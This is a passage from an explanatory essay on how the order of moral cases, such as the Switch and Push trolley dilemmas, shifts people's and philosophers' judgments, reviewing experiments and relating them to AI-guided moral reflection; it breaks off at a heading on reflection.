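# Order Effects on Moral Judgment and the Sequencing of Questions in AI-Guided Reflection

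## What an order effect is and why a guide must choose an order

An order effect on moral judgment occurs when people judge the same case or principle differently depending on the order in which they encounter cases or arguments. Researchers have studied these effects mainly with short written dilemmas. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012) that professional philosophers show them too. These effects now matter in practice because people have begun to discuss moral questions with AI systems. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' own accounts, some users describe thinking through ethical dilemmas with a chatbot, while others doubt that an AI should have any part in shaping moral beliefs. Questions in a conversation come one after another, so whoever leads it has to decide which comes first.

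Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that she wants to work out for herself when, if ever, it is right to kill one person to save several. The assistant plans to raise two cases from the philosophical literature that would help her. In the Switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which stops the trolley but kills that person.

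If the assistant opens with Switch, she comes to Push as a variation on something she has just approved or rejected. If it opens with Push, she comes to Switch having just decided whether one may shove a stranger to his death. Putting both cases in one message does not remove the problem, because she still reads one first, and judging two cases side by side has effects of its own. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) compared people who considered the trolley and footbridge problems together with people who saw them separately, and the two procedures produced different judgments. The assistant also cannot leave the choice to her, because she does not know what she is choosing between until she has read both cases.

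### The doctrine of the double effect

The number of deaths is the same in both cases, yet many people think diverting the trolley is permissible and pushing is wrong. Philosophers often appeal here to the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional formulation from Joseph Mangan, which sets four conditions for an act with a good and a bad effect. The act must be good or at least neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the reason for acting must be serious enough to justify the harm.

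The third condition separates the two trolley cases. In Switch, the bystander's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, so the one person's death contributes nothing to the rescue. In Push, the plan can't work without the heavy person. A critic can reply that the pusher needs only the person's body in the way, not the person's death, so the death looks like a side effect after all. Warren Quinn answered by revising the distinction so that the more objectionable kind of harm comes from deliberately involving people in something because their involvement serves one's purpose, whether or not the harm itself is useful.

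Philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine explains the common reaction to the two cases. Some take the reaction as evidence that ordinary moral judgment distinguishes between means and side effects. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make the cases famous, came to think that the bystander may not turn the trolley either. Others take no position on the verdicts but deny that the doctrine could explain why diverting the trolley would be permissible. The cases also differ in other ways. Pushing involves physical contact and the force of one's own muscles, and it acts on the victim rather than on the trolley, so a person might judge the cases differently without considering the doctrine.

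For the woman in the conversation, though, the doctrine is a natural next topic. If she has judged the cases differently, she has some reason to accept a principle that distinguishes between them, and if she has judged them alike, she has some reason to reject it. So if the order of the cases changed her judgment of one, it could also change the principle she takes from the conversation.

### Order between cases and order within a case

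Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, distinguish the order of whole cases, as when someone judges Push before Switch, from the order of information within a case, as when a description of Push mentions the death before or after the five survivors. Most of the evidence on moral judgment concerns the order of cases.

Much of the research on the order of information is about courtrooms. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado gave participants the summary of a criminal case with four pieces each of prosecution and defence evidence, and varied which side came first. In a primacy effect, the earlier material has more influence on the final judgment, and in a recency effect, the later material does. Qiao and Lagnado also varied when people had to answer, since a juror who revises an opinion after every piece of evidence may weigh the evidence differently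 from one who waits until the end.

A conversation contains both kinds of order. The assistant decides which dilemma to raise first. Once the user is considering whether to push someone in front of the trolley, it also decides whether to present the argument for saving more people before or after the objection that nobody may use a person to stop a trolley. Findings about the order of dilemmas may not apply to the order of arguments, because two dilemmas call for two judgments, one of which may affect the other, while two arguments about the same act bear on a single judgment that has to take account of both.

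### How researchers measure the effect

In the standard experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant to judge case A and then case B, or B and then A, and compare the two groups' answers to the same case. With the trolley pair, they compare the Switch ratings of people who judged Switch first with those of people who had just judged Push. A gap between Switch and Push ratings does not itself show an order effect, because the acts differ and people may have good reason to rate them differently.

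Suppose 80 out of 100 people approve of diverting the trolley when Switch comes first, and 60 out of another 100 approve when it follows Push. The order effect on Switch is then 20 percentage points. The effect on Push has to be measured separately and may be quite different. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025), which applies the method of trolley studies to law, calls a case labile if responses to it change with its position and stable if they do not. One case in a pair can be labile while the other is stable.

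Researchers compare groups because a person can judge the Switch case for the first time only once. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything but the sequence, so a difference too large to attribute to chance must come from the sequence. But the result describes the group as a whole. A gap of 20 percentage points could mean that 20 people in every hundred would have answered differently in the other order, or that 30 would have moved one way and 10 the other, and researchers cannot tell which people would have changed their answers. The woman talking to the assistant has even less evidence, because she goes through only one sequence and cannot tell from her own experience what she would have said after the other.

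The response scale partly determines what counts as a difference. Wiegmann and colleagues used a six-point scale with no midpoint, so every rating favours either acting or not acting. They argue that an order effect is more troubling when it moves people from one side to the other. If everyone in one group answered six and everyone in the other answered four, the averages would be far apart, but every participant would still favour the action. Their argument seems right if the question is whether to pull the lever, but it is less convincing for someone trying to work out how confident to be, and a moderate shift in confidence could still change a later decision.

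Researchers can also look for order effects on the principles people endorse. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman first had participants rate two trolley-type cases on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. Later in the questionnaire, they asked about the doctrine of the double effect in plain words. If one person dies in the course of a rescue, is it morally better, worse or no different when the death is the means of the rescue rather than a side effect? When one group rates Switch first and the other rates it second, the second group has already read another case and might have learned something from it. By the time participants reach the question about the doctrine, both groups have read the same two cases, so only the order can explain a difference between them.

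### The isolated judgment as a baseline

An isolated judgment is one a person makes about a case before seeing any others. A two-case experiment doesn't need a separate group to measure it, because no case comes before the first one a participant judges. Longer sequences do need a separate group. Wiegmann and colleagues used five trolley scenarios, three of which were always in the middle, so they first asked 100 students to judge one scenario each, with twenty students per scenario. They then ran the full sequence in both directions with other people.

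Without a baseline rating for each case in isolation, a difference between two orders shows that the sequence mattered, but not which sequence changed people's ratings or in which direction. Suppose people who see a case in isolation rate it +2 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. If a participant rates another case −4 and then rates this one −2, her rating has moved from the expected +2 toward her previous rating, which is called transfer. If she rates it +4 instead, her rating has moved away from the previous one, which is called contrast.

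A person's judgment of a case seen in isolation doesn't always reflect her real view better than a later one, because a first reaction can miss something relevant. Someone who sees the Switch case alone may think only about the number of lives at stake. The Push case may then change her judgment of Switch by reminding her that the one person on the side track has a claim not to die for other people's benefit.

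Isolated judgments can also conflict with comparative ones. The six studies in *Moral preference reversals* examined killing one person directly to save many and killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who rated the acts separately judged the direct killing worse, but the ranking reversed when people compared the two. Anyone who takes isolated judgments as the truth has to explain why the comparison, in which people could see more of what was at stake, should count for less. The reply that comparison exaggerates the importance of numbers would need an argument beyond the ratings themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* makes the general point that if people consistently think about morality in some odd way, we can't tell from the data alone whether that is what moral reasoning is like or a failure to reason responsibly.

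### Reflective equilibrium and the reflection assistant

The woman in the example is seeking what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting judgments about cases and general principles to each other until they fit. She may reject a principle because it has an unacceptable result in some case, or change her mind about the case because the principle seems too plausible to give up. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, introduce the idea with someone who wavers over the Push case. This person has agreed to divert the trolley, which favors pushing, but also thinks that pushing is a more direct kind of involvement.

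John Rawls, who proposed the method for ethics, wanted it to start from considered judgments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as those people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain from the answer. A person can meet all these conditions whether they considered Push or Switch first. Rawls also wanted people to consider every plausible principle and all the relevant arguments, though he doubted anyone could. In practice, someone selects what to consider and in what order. Some philosophers treat the order as part of the method. *Directed reflective equilibrium* (Slavny, Spiekermann and colleagues, 2020) offers guidance on how to order different types of cases.

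A reflection assistant is an AI system that helps a person work out their own moral view by presenting cases, questions and arguments. Similar systems already exist, though their subject is not always moral. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants spend seven minutes with a language model before they discuss a policy in groups of three. The model is instructed to stay neutral while helping them put their views into words, separate what they know from what they assume, and explore opposing perspectives. A comparison group works alone through three written questions: what is your view, what do you know and what are you assuming, and how might an opponent reason? Even these three questions have an order, in which participants commit to a position before they imagine anyone else's, and a designer could have had them start with the opponent.

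In *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), a study of support for big personal decisions, the model chooses the order of the baseline agent's questions. At each turn the agent asks one short question based on the conversation so far. The question must be neutral and non-leading, and it must not introduce a new viewpoint. These rules apply to each question separately, so a series of questions could follow them all and still come in an order that makes one conclusion easier to reach than another.

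If an assistant that gives verdicts tells the woman that pushing is wrong, she knows what it has concluded and can ask for its reasons or seek a second opinion. A reflection assistant leaves her to reach a conclusion herself. She then has every reason to regard that conclusion as her own, which is the appeal of this approach, but also why she would find it hard to notice if the order of the questions had influenced her.

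How much this matters depends first on how large order effects are and how far they extend beyond trolley cases and questionnaires. A second question is whether an assistant that must choose some order can avoid steering, which means choosing what to present, or when, because of the conclusion it will lead the person to. If no order is neutral, good intentions may not be enough. The assistant could randomize the order, as experimenters do, but they randomize to detect the effect, and it is unclear what randomizing would do for a person who has the conversation only once.

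## Experiments in which reordering cases changes the verdict

In most experiments with the two trolley cases, people are less willing to divert the trolley in Switch if they have just judged Push, while their judgments of Push hardly depend on the order. Several researchers came across this pattern in studies that had another purpose, and no one tested it directly until some years later.

### Early findings

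Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people sets of dilemmas in one of two opposite orders. One set contained Switch and two medical cases. In one medical case, five dying people can be saved only by a brain scan that kills a healthy person, and in the other, only by killing a healthy person for his organs. Participants rated how much they agreed with acting, on a scale from −5 to +5. Average agreement with diverting the trolley in Switch was 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it came after the medical cases. Ratings of the medical cases were almost the same in both orders.

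Petrinovich and O'Neill did not report this as an order effect. They had tested whether order changed the pattern of ratings across all three dilemmas, and the result was not significant. Wiegmann and colleagues reanalysed the data, comparing only the Switch ratings, and found a difference just large enough to be significant. In a set of three trolley cases, they found that agreement fell in Switch and in a case where a button makes the trolley jump onto a bridge and run someone over, but not in Push. In a set of five dilemmas with different settings, order affected only one. Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that order mattered when all the dilemmas were of one kind and had no major effect otherwise.

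Comparing eleven dilemmas one at a time can produce an occasional difference by chance, so the reanalysis was better for suggesting a pattern than for confirming one. But whenever the order made a difference, people agreed less with an act they would normally accept if they had just judged a less acceptable one.

In 2008 Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, in *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*, reported the same pattern in the yes-or-no answers of 62 Italian law students. Of those who read Switch first, 94% said that pulling the lever was morally acceptable, compared with 78% of those who read Push first. Acceptance of pushing was 48% when Push came first and 46% when it came after Switch. On its own, the gap on Switch could be chance, because only 2 of the 35 students who read Switch first and 6 of the 27 who read Push first called pulling the lever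 unacceptable. The gap was wider on whether pulling the lever was obligatory, with 34% saying it was when Switch came first and 11% when it came after Push.

The order also affected how the students described the act. When Switch came first, 29% said that whoever pulls the lever intentionally kills the person on the side track, compared with 59% when Switch came after Push. Someone who regards the death in Switch as intended cannot use the doctrine of the double effect to distinguish the two cases. Yet the two groups later answered general questions almost identically, and 74% of each saw a moral difference between killing someone intentionally and letting someone die. The order of the cases may therefore change what a person thinks her general opinion applies to without changing the opinion itself.

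Reading both cases in advance does not seem to prevent the effect. *On the Robustness of Intuitions in the two best-known Trolley Dilemmas* (Wiegmann, Lippold and Grigull, 2013) describes an experiment by Lombrozo (2009) in which participants could read both dilemmas before judging either. Those who saw Switch first still rated it more permissible than did those who saw it after Push.

### Five trolley cases in two opposite orders

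To test the pattern on new data, Wiegmann and colleagues wrote a series of five cases that leads from Push to Switch (which they call Standard) in small steps. In every case a runaway train is heading for three railway workers, and an employee named Karl can save them only by doing something that kills one other person:

- In Push, he pushes a large person off a bridge to stop the train.
- In Trap, he presses a button that opens a trapdoor under a person on the bridge, who falls and stops the train.
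- In Redirect, he steers a second train, with a person inside, into the path of the runaway train.
- In Run Over, he steers an empty train into its path, and the empty train runs over someone on the connecting track.
- In Switch, he diverts the runaway train itself onto a track where it kills one person.

Fifty people, with an average age of 23, judged all five cases on a computer. Half saw the cases in order from Push to Switch, and half from Switch to Push. They rated whether Karl should act on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). They had to answer each case before seeing the next and could not go back. The isolated judgments come from the 100 students who judged one case each. In the table, a rating of 3 or below counts as disagreement.

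| | Push | Trap | Redirect | Run Over | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed, case seen alone (20 people each) | 80% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Disagreed, Switch-to-Push order (25 people) | 76% | 52% | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| Disagreed, Push-to-Switch order (25 people) | 80% | 80% | 72% | 72% | 68% |
| Average rating, case seen alone | 1.95 | 3.40 | 4.15 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Average rating, Switch-to-Push order | 2.16 | 3.24 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 4.08 |
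| Average rating, Push-to-Switch order | 2.16 | 2.12 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.68 |

When Switch came first, 32% disagreed with diverting the train, and when it came last, 68% did, so the majority verdict reversed. Push received exactly the same average rating in both orders. The article's text gives 72% instead of 68%, but its table gives 68%, which matches the researchers' count of individual answers (17 out of 25). With the corrected figure, the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the two groups' answers differ from what chance would produce, falls from 9.68 to about 6.5, but the difference is still significant.

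These samples are small, and the table gives some idea of how much their results vary. People who judged Switch first in the series and people who judged it alone had not seen any other case, yet 32% of the first group (8 of 25) disagreed with diverting the train, against 15% of the second (3 of 20). This gap may be due to chance, though the setting may also have made some difference, because the researchers tested the first group in a laboratory and approached the second on campus. The 36-point gap between the two orders is twice as large and comes from random assignment, so there is good reason to believe that order had an effect, but the size of that effect is much less certain.

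The gap arose because people who began by disagreeing tended to keep disagreeing through the series, while those who began by approving tended to change their answer. Seventeen of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push still disagreed when they reached Switch. Eleven of the 17 who began by approving of Switch disagreed by the time they reached Push.

As a result, people who started with Push also saw less difference between the cases. On average, they rated Switch 0.52 points higher than Push, compared with 1.92 points higher for people who started with Switch. For the woman talking to the assistant, the size of that difference could matter more than either rating, since it affects whether she sees any need for the doctrine of the double effect.

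Wiegmann and colleagues had predicted that only acts people normally accept would be labile. But Trap's average rating in isolation was 3.40, slightly on the side of disagreement, and it still dropped to 2.12 after Push. They concluded that a case can be labile even if people find it unacceptable, as long as they find it less objectionable than the case before it.

### Whether small steps make the effect stronger

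Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment was the first to move the average judgment of Switch from approval to disapproval, and they thought its small steps might be the reason. Someone who rejects Push and goes straight to Switch can justify a new answer by pointing to any of several differences, such as the physical contact. In the five-case series, each act closely resembles the one before, so there is no obvious point to change from "no" to "yes". A person who has just refused to open a trapdoor under someone may see little reason to allow steering an occupied train into a collision, and after refusing that, little reason to allow the next act.

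This would matter for a reflection assistant, because taking someone through a series of closely related cases is a natural way to help her find out which feature she cares about. But Wiegmann and colleagues did not compare small steps with going directly from one case to the other, and later results make their suggestion less convincing. In the 2013 experiments by Wiegmann and colleagues, 131 people judged only Switch and Push, also on a six-point scale. The average rating of Switch was 4.45 when it came first and 3.02 when it came straight after Push. This drop of 1.43 points, with no cases in between, was about the same as the drop of 1.40 in the five-case series.

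Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, also skipped the intermediate cases and found a smaller drop in Switch ratings, from 4.02 to 3.28. The size of the drop therefore varies considerably between samples, even without intermediate cases. A large drop can occur without small steps, though they may still strengthen the effect.

### Repeated and failed experiments

Studies of larger groups of lay people have also found lower ratings of Switch after Push. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found this drop among 162 people recruited online. Ratings of Switch differed between the two orders by 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect. Ratings of Push did not differ significantly. Wiegmann and Okan repeated the five-case series with students and again found lower ratings only when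 the series began with Push.

Wiegmann and Okan also tried to make people more willing to push. They asked 35 students who started with Switch to justify their answer, hoping that a reason such as saving as many people as possible would stay with them until Push. In another version, they opened the series with a case in which there was time to save either one person or three. Neither change affected the later ratings. The justification experiment is weak evidence because its comparison group was small and had taken part a few weeks earlier, but its result is consistent with the other results on Push.

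In 2011 Broeders and colleagues reported the opposite, that reminding people of a rule, either "Save lives" or "Do not kill", changed their judgments of Push but not of Switch. Wiegmann and colleagues repeated the first of the three experiments. Participants read a story about United Nations soldiers whose orders rested on one of the two rules, wrote about what the rule meant in their own lives, and then judged one trolley case. The rule made no difference to judgments of either case, among 341 people online or among 172 in a laboratory. Wiegmann and colleagues did not repeat the other two experiments, which conveyed the rule through a puzzle and through subliminal messages. Still, the failure to replicate the first suggests that thinking about a rule influences the next judgment less than giving a verdict on a case does.

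The experiment with 131 people also let participants change their rating of the first case after they had judged both. Those who had started with Switch lowered its average rating from 4.45 to 3.88, while those who had started with Push barely changed its rating, from 2.40 to 2.44. Everyone had seen both cases by then, but people who had started with Push still gave Switch a lower average rating, 3.02. The revisions narrowed the gap in Switch ratings between the two orders, but more than half of it remained.

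Judgments of Push stayed stable across all these experiments, but judgments of a close analogue changed with the order. In one experiment by Mihailov and colleagues, 311 people considered whether to break one teacup to save five, either by diverting a toy train towards it or by throwing it at a toy truck. People found diverting the train less acceptable if they had first considered throwing the cup, just as they find Switch less acceptable after Push. But they also found throwing the cup more acceptable if they had first considered diverting the train. With so little at stake, people carried a favourable judgment forward as well as an unfavourable one. When another 333 people judged whether the same acts broke a household rule against breaking teacups, the order had no significant effect.

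Mihailov and colleagues also replaced the push with a trapdoor that opens by remote control. The gap between the two cases again depended on their order, but judgments of each case alone did not change significantly. Whether order changes the judgment of a case therefore depends on what people stand to lose, how the act works and which question participants answer. The results for Push are not a safe guide to the many untested cases an assistant would use.

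### Organ donation and killings at sea

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports five studies with 1,023 participants in all. Order matters particularly in courts because later courts often follow earlier decisions, so the order in which cases happen to arrive could shape the law for years.

The 199 participants in Study 1 imagined being a judge. In the case before them, a hospital patient wants to end his life there so that doctors can transplant his organs to two people who will otherwise die, and he and the hospital ask the court whether this would be lawful. The patient has multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. Each participant granted or refused the application in both versions, one after the other, and rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 100.

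Study 2 was based on an English case of 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors stood trial for killing and eating a cabin boy. The 210 participants acted as jurors in two imaginary trials. In the apprentice case, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice and do so while he sleeps. In the captain case, all three men agree to draw lots. The captain loses and lets the others kill him. The survivors argue that they had to kill to stay alive. Participants gave a verdict of guilty or not guilty and rated from 0 to 100 how reasonable this defence was.

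In Study 3, the researchers retested the apprentice case with different people. One group of about 100 judged it on its own, and another judged it after the captain case.

| | Harsh verdicts, no earlier case | Harsh verdicts, after the other case | Average rating, no earlier case | Average rating, after the other case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis: application refused | 38% | 61% | 57.9 | 43.4 |
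| Depression: application refused | 79% | 91% | 32.8 | 27.2 |
| Captain: guilty | 37% | 48% | 69.3 | 64.4 |
| Apprentice: guilty (Study 2) | 71% | 82% | 51.5 | 36.2 |
| Apprentice: guilty (Study 3) | 71% | 92% | 3.05 out of 7 | 2.31 out of 7 |

Verdicts on the multiple sclerosis case depended on order, as they did for Switch. A majority granted the application when they saw this case first, but a majority refused it right after considering the patient with depression. This is transfer, because judgments moved toward the verdict on the earlier case.

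Verdicts in the apprentice case moved the other way. Participants were already inclined to convict the captain and the mate, and they became more severe after the captain case, which most of them had judged leniently. This is a contrast effect, whereas earlier researchers who reversed a pair of dilemmas had reported only transfer. The contrast appeared again in Study 3, where convictions rose from 71% to 92%. A designer therefore cannot assume that a mild case will make people judge the next one more mildly, because it may instead give them a better alternative to compare with a worse act.

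The researchers describe one case in each pair as labile and the other as stable. The average ratings support this distinction, but the verdicts support it less clearly. In Study 2, guilty verdicts rose by about 11 percentage points in the supposedly labile apprentice case and by about 10 in the supposedly stable captain case, and neither rise was statistically significant. In Study 1, refusals in the supposedly stable depression case rose significantly, from 79% to 91%, when it followed the multiple sclerosis case. Refusal was the less common verdict on the multiple sclerosis case, so this rise is a small contrast effect in the same study that found transfer.

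In every row of the table, people were also harsher when another case had come first. If people become stricter about taking a life once they have thought about one such case, that would explain both the transfer and the contrast. It can't be a general rule, though, because Push ratings do not fall after Switch. Several of the changes in the table are also too small to be certain. Having another group judge an unrelated case first could test this explanation.

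When the researchers asked participants in Study 2 whether their response to the first case had affected their response to the second, 61% said it had not, and some of them may have been right.

### Attempts to produce the effect without the other case

One explanation for the contrast is that the captain case makes people realize that the sailors could have drawn lots. If so, telling them about this option should have the same effect as having them judge the captain case. The researchers tested this in Study 3 with a third group, who judged only the apprentice case but also read a short closing speech in which the prosecutor said that drawing lots would have been fairer. In this group 75% convicted, not significantly more than the 71% who convicted without reading the speech, and well below the 92% who convicted after judging the captain case.

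The speech may have been too dry. In Study 5, 200 people read either a neutral speech or a vivid one about the whaling ship *Essex*, whose starving crew drew lots after the ship sank in 1820. The conviction rates were 63% with the neutral speech and 68% with the story, again not a significant difference. Some people did take the idea from the story. When the researchers later asked what the sailors could have done differently, 37% of those who had read it mentioned a fairer way of choosing, compared with 9% of the others.

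But most readers of the story did not mention it, so an effect on those who did could have been too small to detect. The victim of the first lottery on the *Essex* was also a junior sailor, aged 17, which makes the story a poor example of how drawing lots protects the weakest member of a crew. These results make the explanation less likely but do not rule it out. They suggest that judging a case can affect people in a way that a brief statement of its main lesson does not.

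Study 4 tested whether people would think of the missing consideration if they talked to each other. Of 114 psychology students, 29 judged the apprentice case alone, and 85 discussed it in 15 small groups, agreed on a verdict and then gave individual verdicts. The conviction rate was 72% in both conditions. The study doesn't show whether discussion protects people from order effects, because none of the students judged a second case. It also provides less evidence than the number of students suggests, because members of the same group tended to agree. In groups that had settled on guilty, only 7 of 64 members gave a different verdict individually.

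### Lay participants, invented cases and quick answers

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or a volunteer from an online panel. The participants in the legal studies were reasonable stand-ins for jurors, but a senior judge would decide whether the hospital could go ahead, and judges can draw on experience and precedents. The researchers suggest that if people change their verdicts because an earlier case reminds them of something they had missed, experienced judges might change theirs less.

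The cases were also imaginary. In the five-case experiment, Wiegmann and colleagues told participants to accept every detail, however unrealistic, and to assume that Karl would not face prosecution. A person deciding whether to stop her father's treatment can't be certain of the outcomes and has no fixed list of options. She may hold her view more firmly because she has thought about it for months, or less firmly because she is frightened, and we can't tell from the trolley experiments which is more likely.

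Participants also answered quickly. In two of the online studies, researchers excluded anyone who finished in less than 40 seconds, which suggests they considered 40 seconds long enough. Participants usually had to answer one case before seeing the next, whereas someone in a conversation can withhold judgment, ask why the second case is supposed to be different, or return to the first. The experiment that let people revise their answers suggests that such freedom would reduce the order effect, but even there they could reconsider only once and had nobody to discuss the cases with.

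The five-case experiment also tested only two of the 120 possible orders, from the least acceptable case to the most acceptable and the reverse. An assistant that responds to what a person says would rarely produce either order, and a mixed order might have a smaller or different effect.

The limitation philosophers have discussed most is that the participants lacked philosophical training. Philosophers compare cases for a living, so one might expect them to know what they think about Switch before anyone mentions Push. Wiegmann and colleagues tested no philosophers, but they thought that, without evidence to the contrary, philosophers would probably respond much as other people do.

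## Experiments with professional philosophers

Wiegmann and colleagues' guess about philosophers was largely right. Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran two experiments in which philosophers' judgments of trolley cases depended on order about as much as other people's did. They found no sign that specializing in ethics or pausing to reflect made the effect smaller. An effect of order on the principles philosophers accept is much less certain, because the first experiment found one and the second did not.

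### The expertise defence

Experimental philosophers use surveys and experiments to study how people judge the cases in philosophical arguments. In the early 2000s they mostly questioned people with no training in philosophy, and they found that answers varied with factors such as cultural background and the order in which the cases were presented. Many philosophers were not troubled by this. They argued that physicists don't give up a theory because lay people have different intuitions about motion, and that philosophers have no more reason to worry about lay reactions to trolley cases. This reply, known as the expertise defence, holds that trained philosophers' judgments about cases should resist irrelevant influences.

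Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that the defence needs philosophers' judgments to differ from lay people's and to be better, in that irrelevant factors influence them less. Knowing a lot of philosophy is not enough, since an ethics professor may have read every published argument about the Push case and still react to it much as her students do.

Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes two ways of being an expert judge of cases. One is mastery, as in chess, where an international master rated 2400 loses fewer than one game in a hundred to a club player rated 1800. If philosophers were that much better than lay people at judging cases, a small order effect would hardly matter. The other is immunity, which requires only that irrelevant factors sway experts less than lay people. Mastery is difficult to test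 in ethics because there is no agreed list of correct answers. Researchers can test immunity by giving philosophers and lay people the same cases and comparing how far an irrelevant factor shifts their answers.

Changing the order of two cases is a good way to test philosophers' moral judgment because it does not change the facts of either case. Researchers can therefore be suspicious of a verdict on Switch that depends on whether Push came first, even if they do not know which verdict is right. A lay person's verdict might change because they learned something from Push that is relevant to Switch, but that explanation is less convincing for philosophers who have taught both cases for years.

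### The 2012 experiment

Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared professional philosophers with two other groups, academics in other fields and people outside academia. The philosophers had graduate degrees in the subject, and most came from highly ranked departments. All three groups judged pairs of cases of three kinds:

- In double effect cases, such as Push and Switch, one person's death is either the means of saving others or a side effect.
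- In moral luck cases, two people behave in the same way with different results. One drunk driver hits a tree, for example, and another hits a girl.
- In action and omission cases, one person does harm and another allows it, as when someone snatches a life vest from a drowning person or fails to offer one.

Most people gave Push and Switch the same rating, but how many did so depended on the order:

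| Rated Push and Switch the same | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The reason, as with lay people, was that judgments of Switch moved towards judgments of Push more than the reverse. The gap between the two orders was 19 percentage points for philosophers and 15 or 16 for the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all three kinds of case, philosophers showed slightly larger order effects than the other groups, though this trend was only marginally significant. The action and omission results are harder to interpret because the two sets of cases shifted in opposite directions.

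Most philosophers could still have stable views despite a gap of 19 points, but the result counts against the expertise defence, which depends on philosophers being less susceptible to order effects than other people.

### Whether the order of cases changed philosophers' principles

*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine of the double effect later in the questionnaire, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. If order made no difference, a gap this wide would occur in about 2% of experiments.

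The gap was wider when Schwitzgebel and Cushman also considered the order of the moral luck cases. Of the philosophers who had seen both pairs in the order that encourages people to rate the cases in each pair differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% of those who had seen both pairs in the opposite order. Among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

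Schwitzgebel thinks the order of the cases first influenced whether philosophers rated Push and Switch alike, and that they then chose a principle to match their ratings. On this account, a philosopher who has just rated the two cases the same has no reason to endorse a doctrine that distinguishes them. Philosophers would be using their skill to find a principle that justifies their verdict, even when the verdict came from something as irrelevant as order.

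One reader of Schwitzgebel's post objected that this makes the proper method of ethics look like a fallacy. Some philosophers think moral principles should be drawn from judgments about cases, and anyone seeking reflective equilibrium has to revise principles in light of cases at least sometimes. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle chosen this way could still be true, and that a person might even defend it soundly. But the judgments it was chosen to fit would have been different if the cases had come in another order. This reply seems right. The woman talking to the assistant would do nothing wrong by testing the doctrine against her two verdicts, but she would have less reason to trust the result if one of those verdicts depended on which case the assistant raised first.

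The evidence was already uneven in 2012. Among philosophers, the order of cases affected endorsement of the doctrine of the double effect and of a principle about moral luck, but not of one about actions and omissions. Among the other participants, order affected only endorsement of the principle about actions and omissions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also had not predicted that the moral luck cases would influence endorsement of the doctrine. For these reasons, the striking gap between 70% and 28% needs to be confirmed by a new experiment.

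### The 2015 experiment

In the 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would reduce the order effect. They emailed members of philosophy and other departments in the United States, except departments they had contacted for the first study. The sample included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had a PhD, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors specializing in ethics.

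Each participant judged Switch and one other case, in random order. For half, the other case was Push, in which someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into the path of a runaway boxcar. For the rest, it was Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. In both Push and Drop, the victim is the means of stopping the boxcar, so the doctrine of the double effect treats the two cases alike, but only Push involves physical contact.

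Half the participants were also in a reflection condition. Their instructions were to consider arguments for and against the answer that first attracted them, and to think about how they would respond if the case were different or described differently. After reading each case, they had to wait 15 seconds before answering, then could take as long as they liked. A philosopher who read Switch under these instructions had a good chance of recognizing the trolley problem and thinking of Push before it appeared.

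On the seven-point scale, higher ratings mean a morally worse act and 4 is the midpoint. The average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, crossing from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for Push fell from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Smaller studies of lay people had found no change in judgments of Push, but a shift this small would be hard to detect without several hundred participants.

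The order again affected how many people gave both cases the same rating:

| Rated the two cases the same | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, ethics specialists | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

More people treated Drop and Switch alike than Push and Switch, as one would expect if physical contact is part of what people dislike about Push. But the order effect persisted without contact, with a gap of 24 points for Drop and 21 for Push.

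Philosophers and non-philosophers showed order effects of about the same size. In one analysis the philosophers' effect was slightly smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had enough participants that even a fairly small advantage for philosophers would very likely have shown up.

#### Reflection

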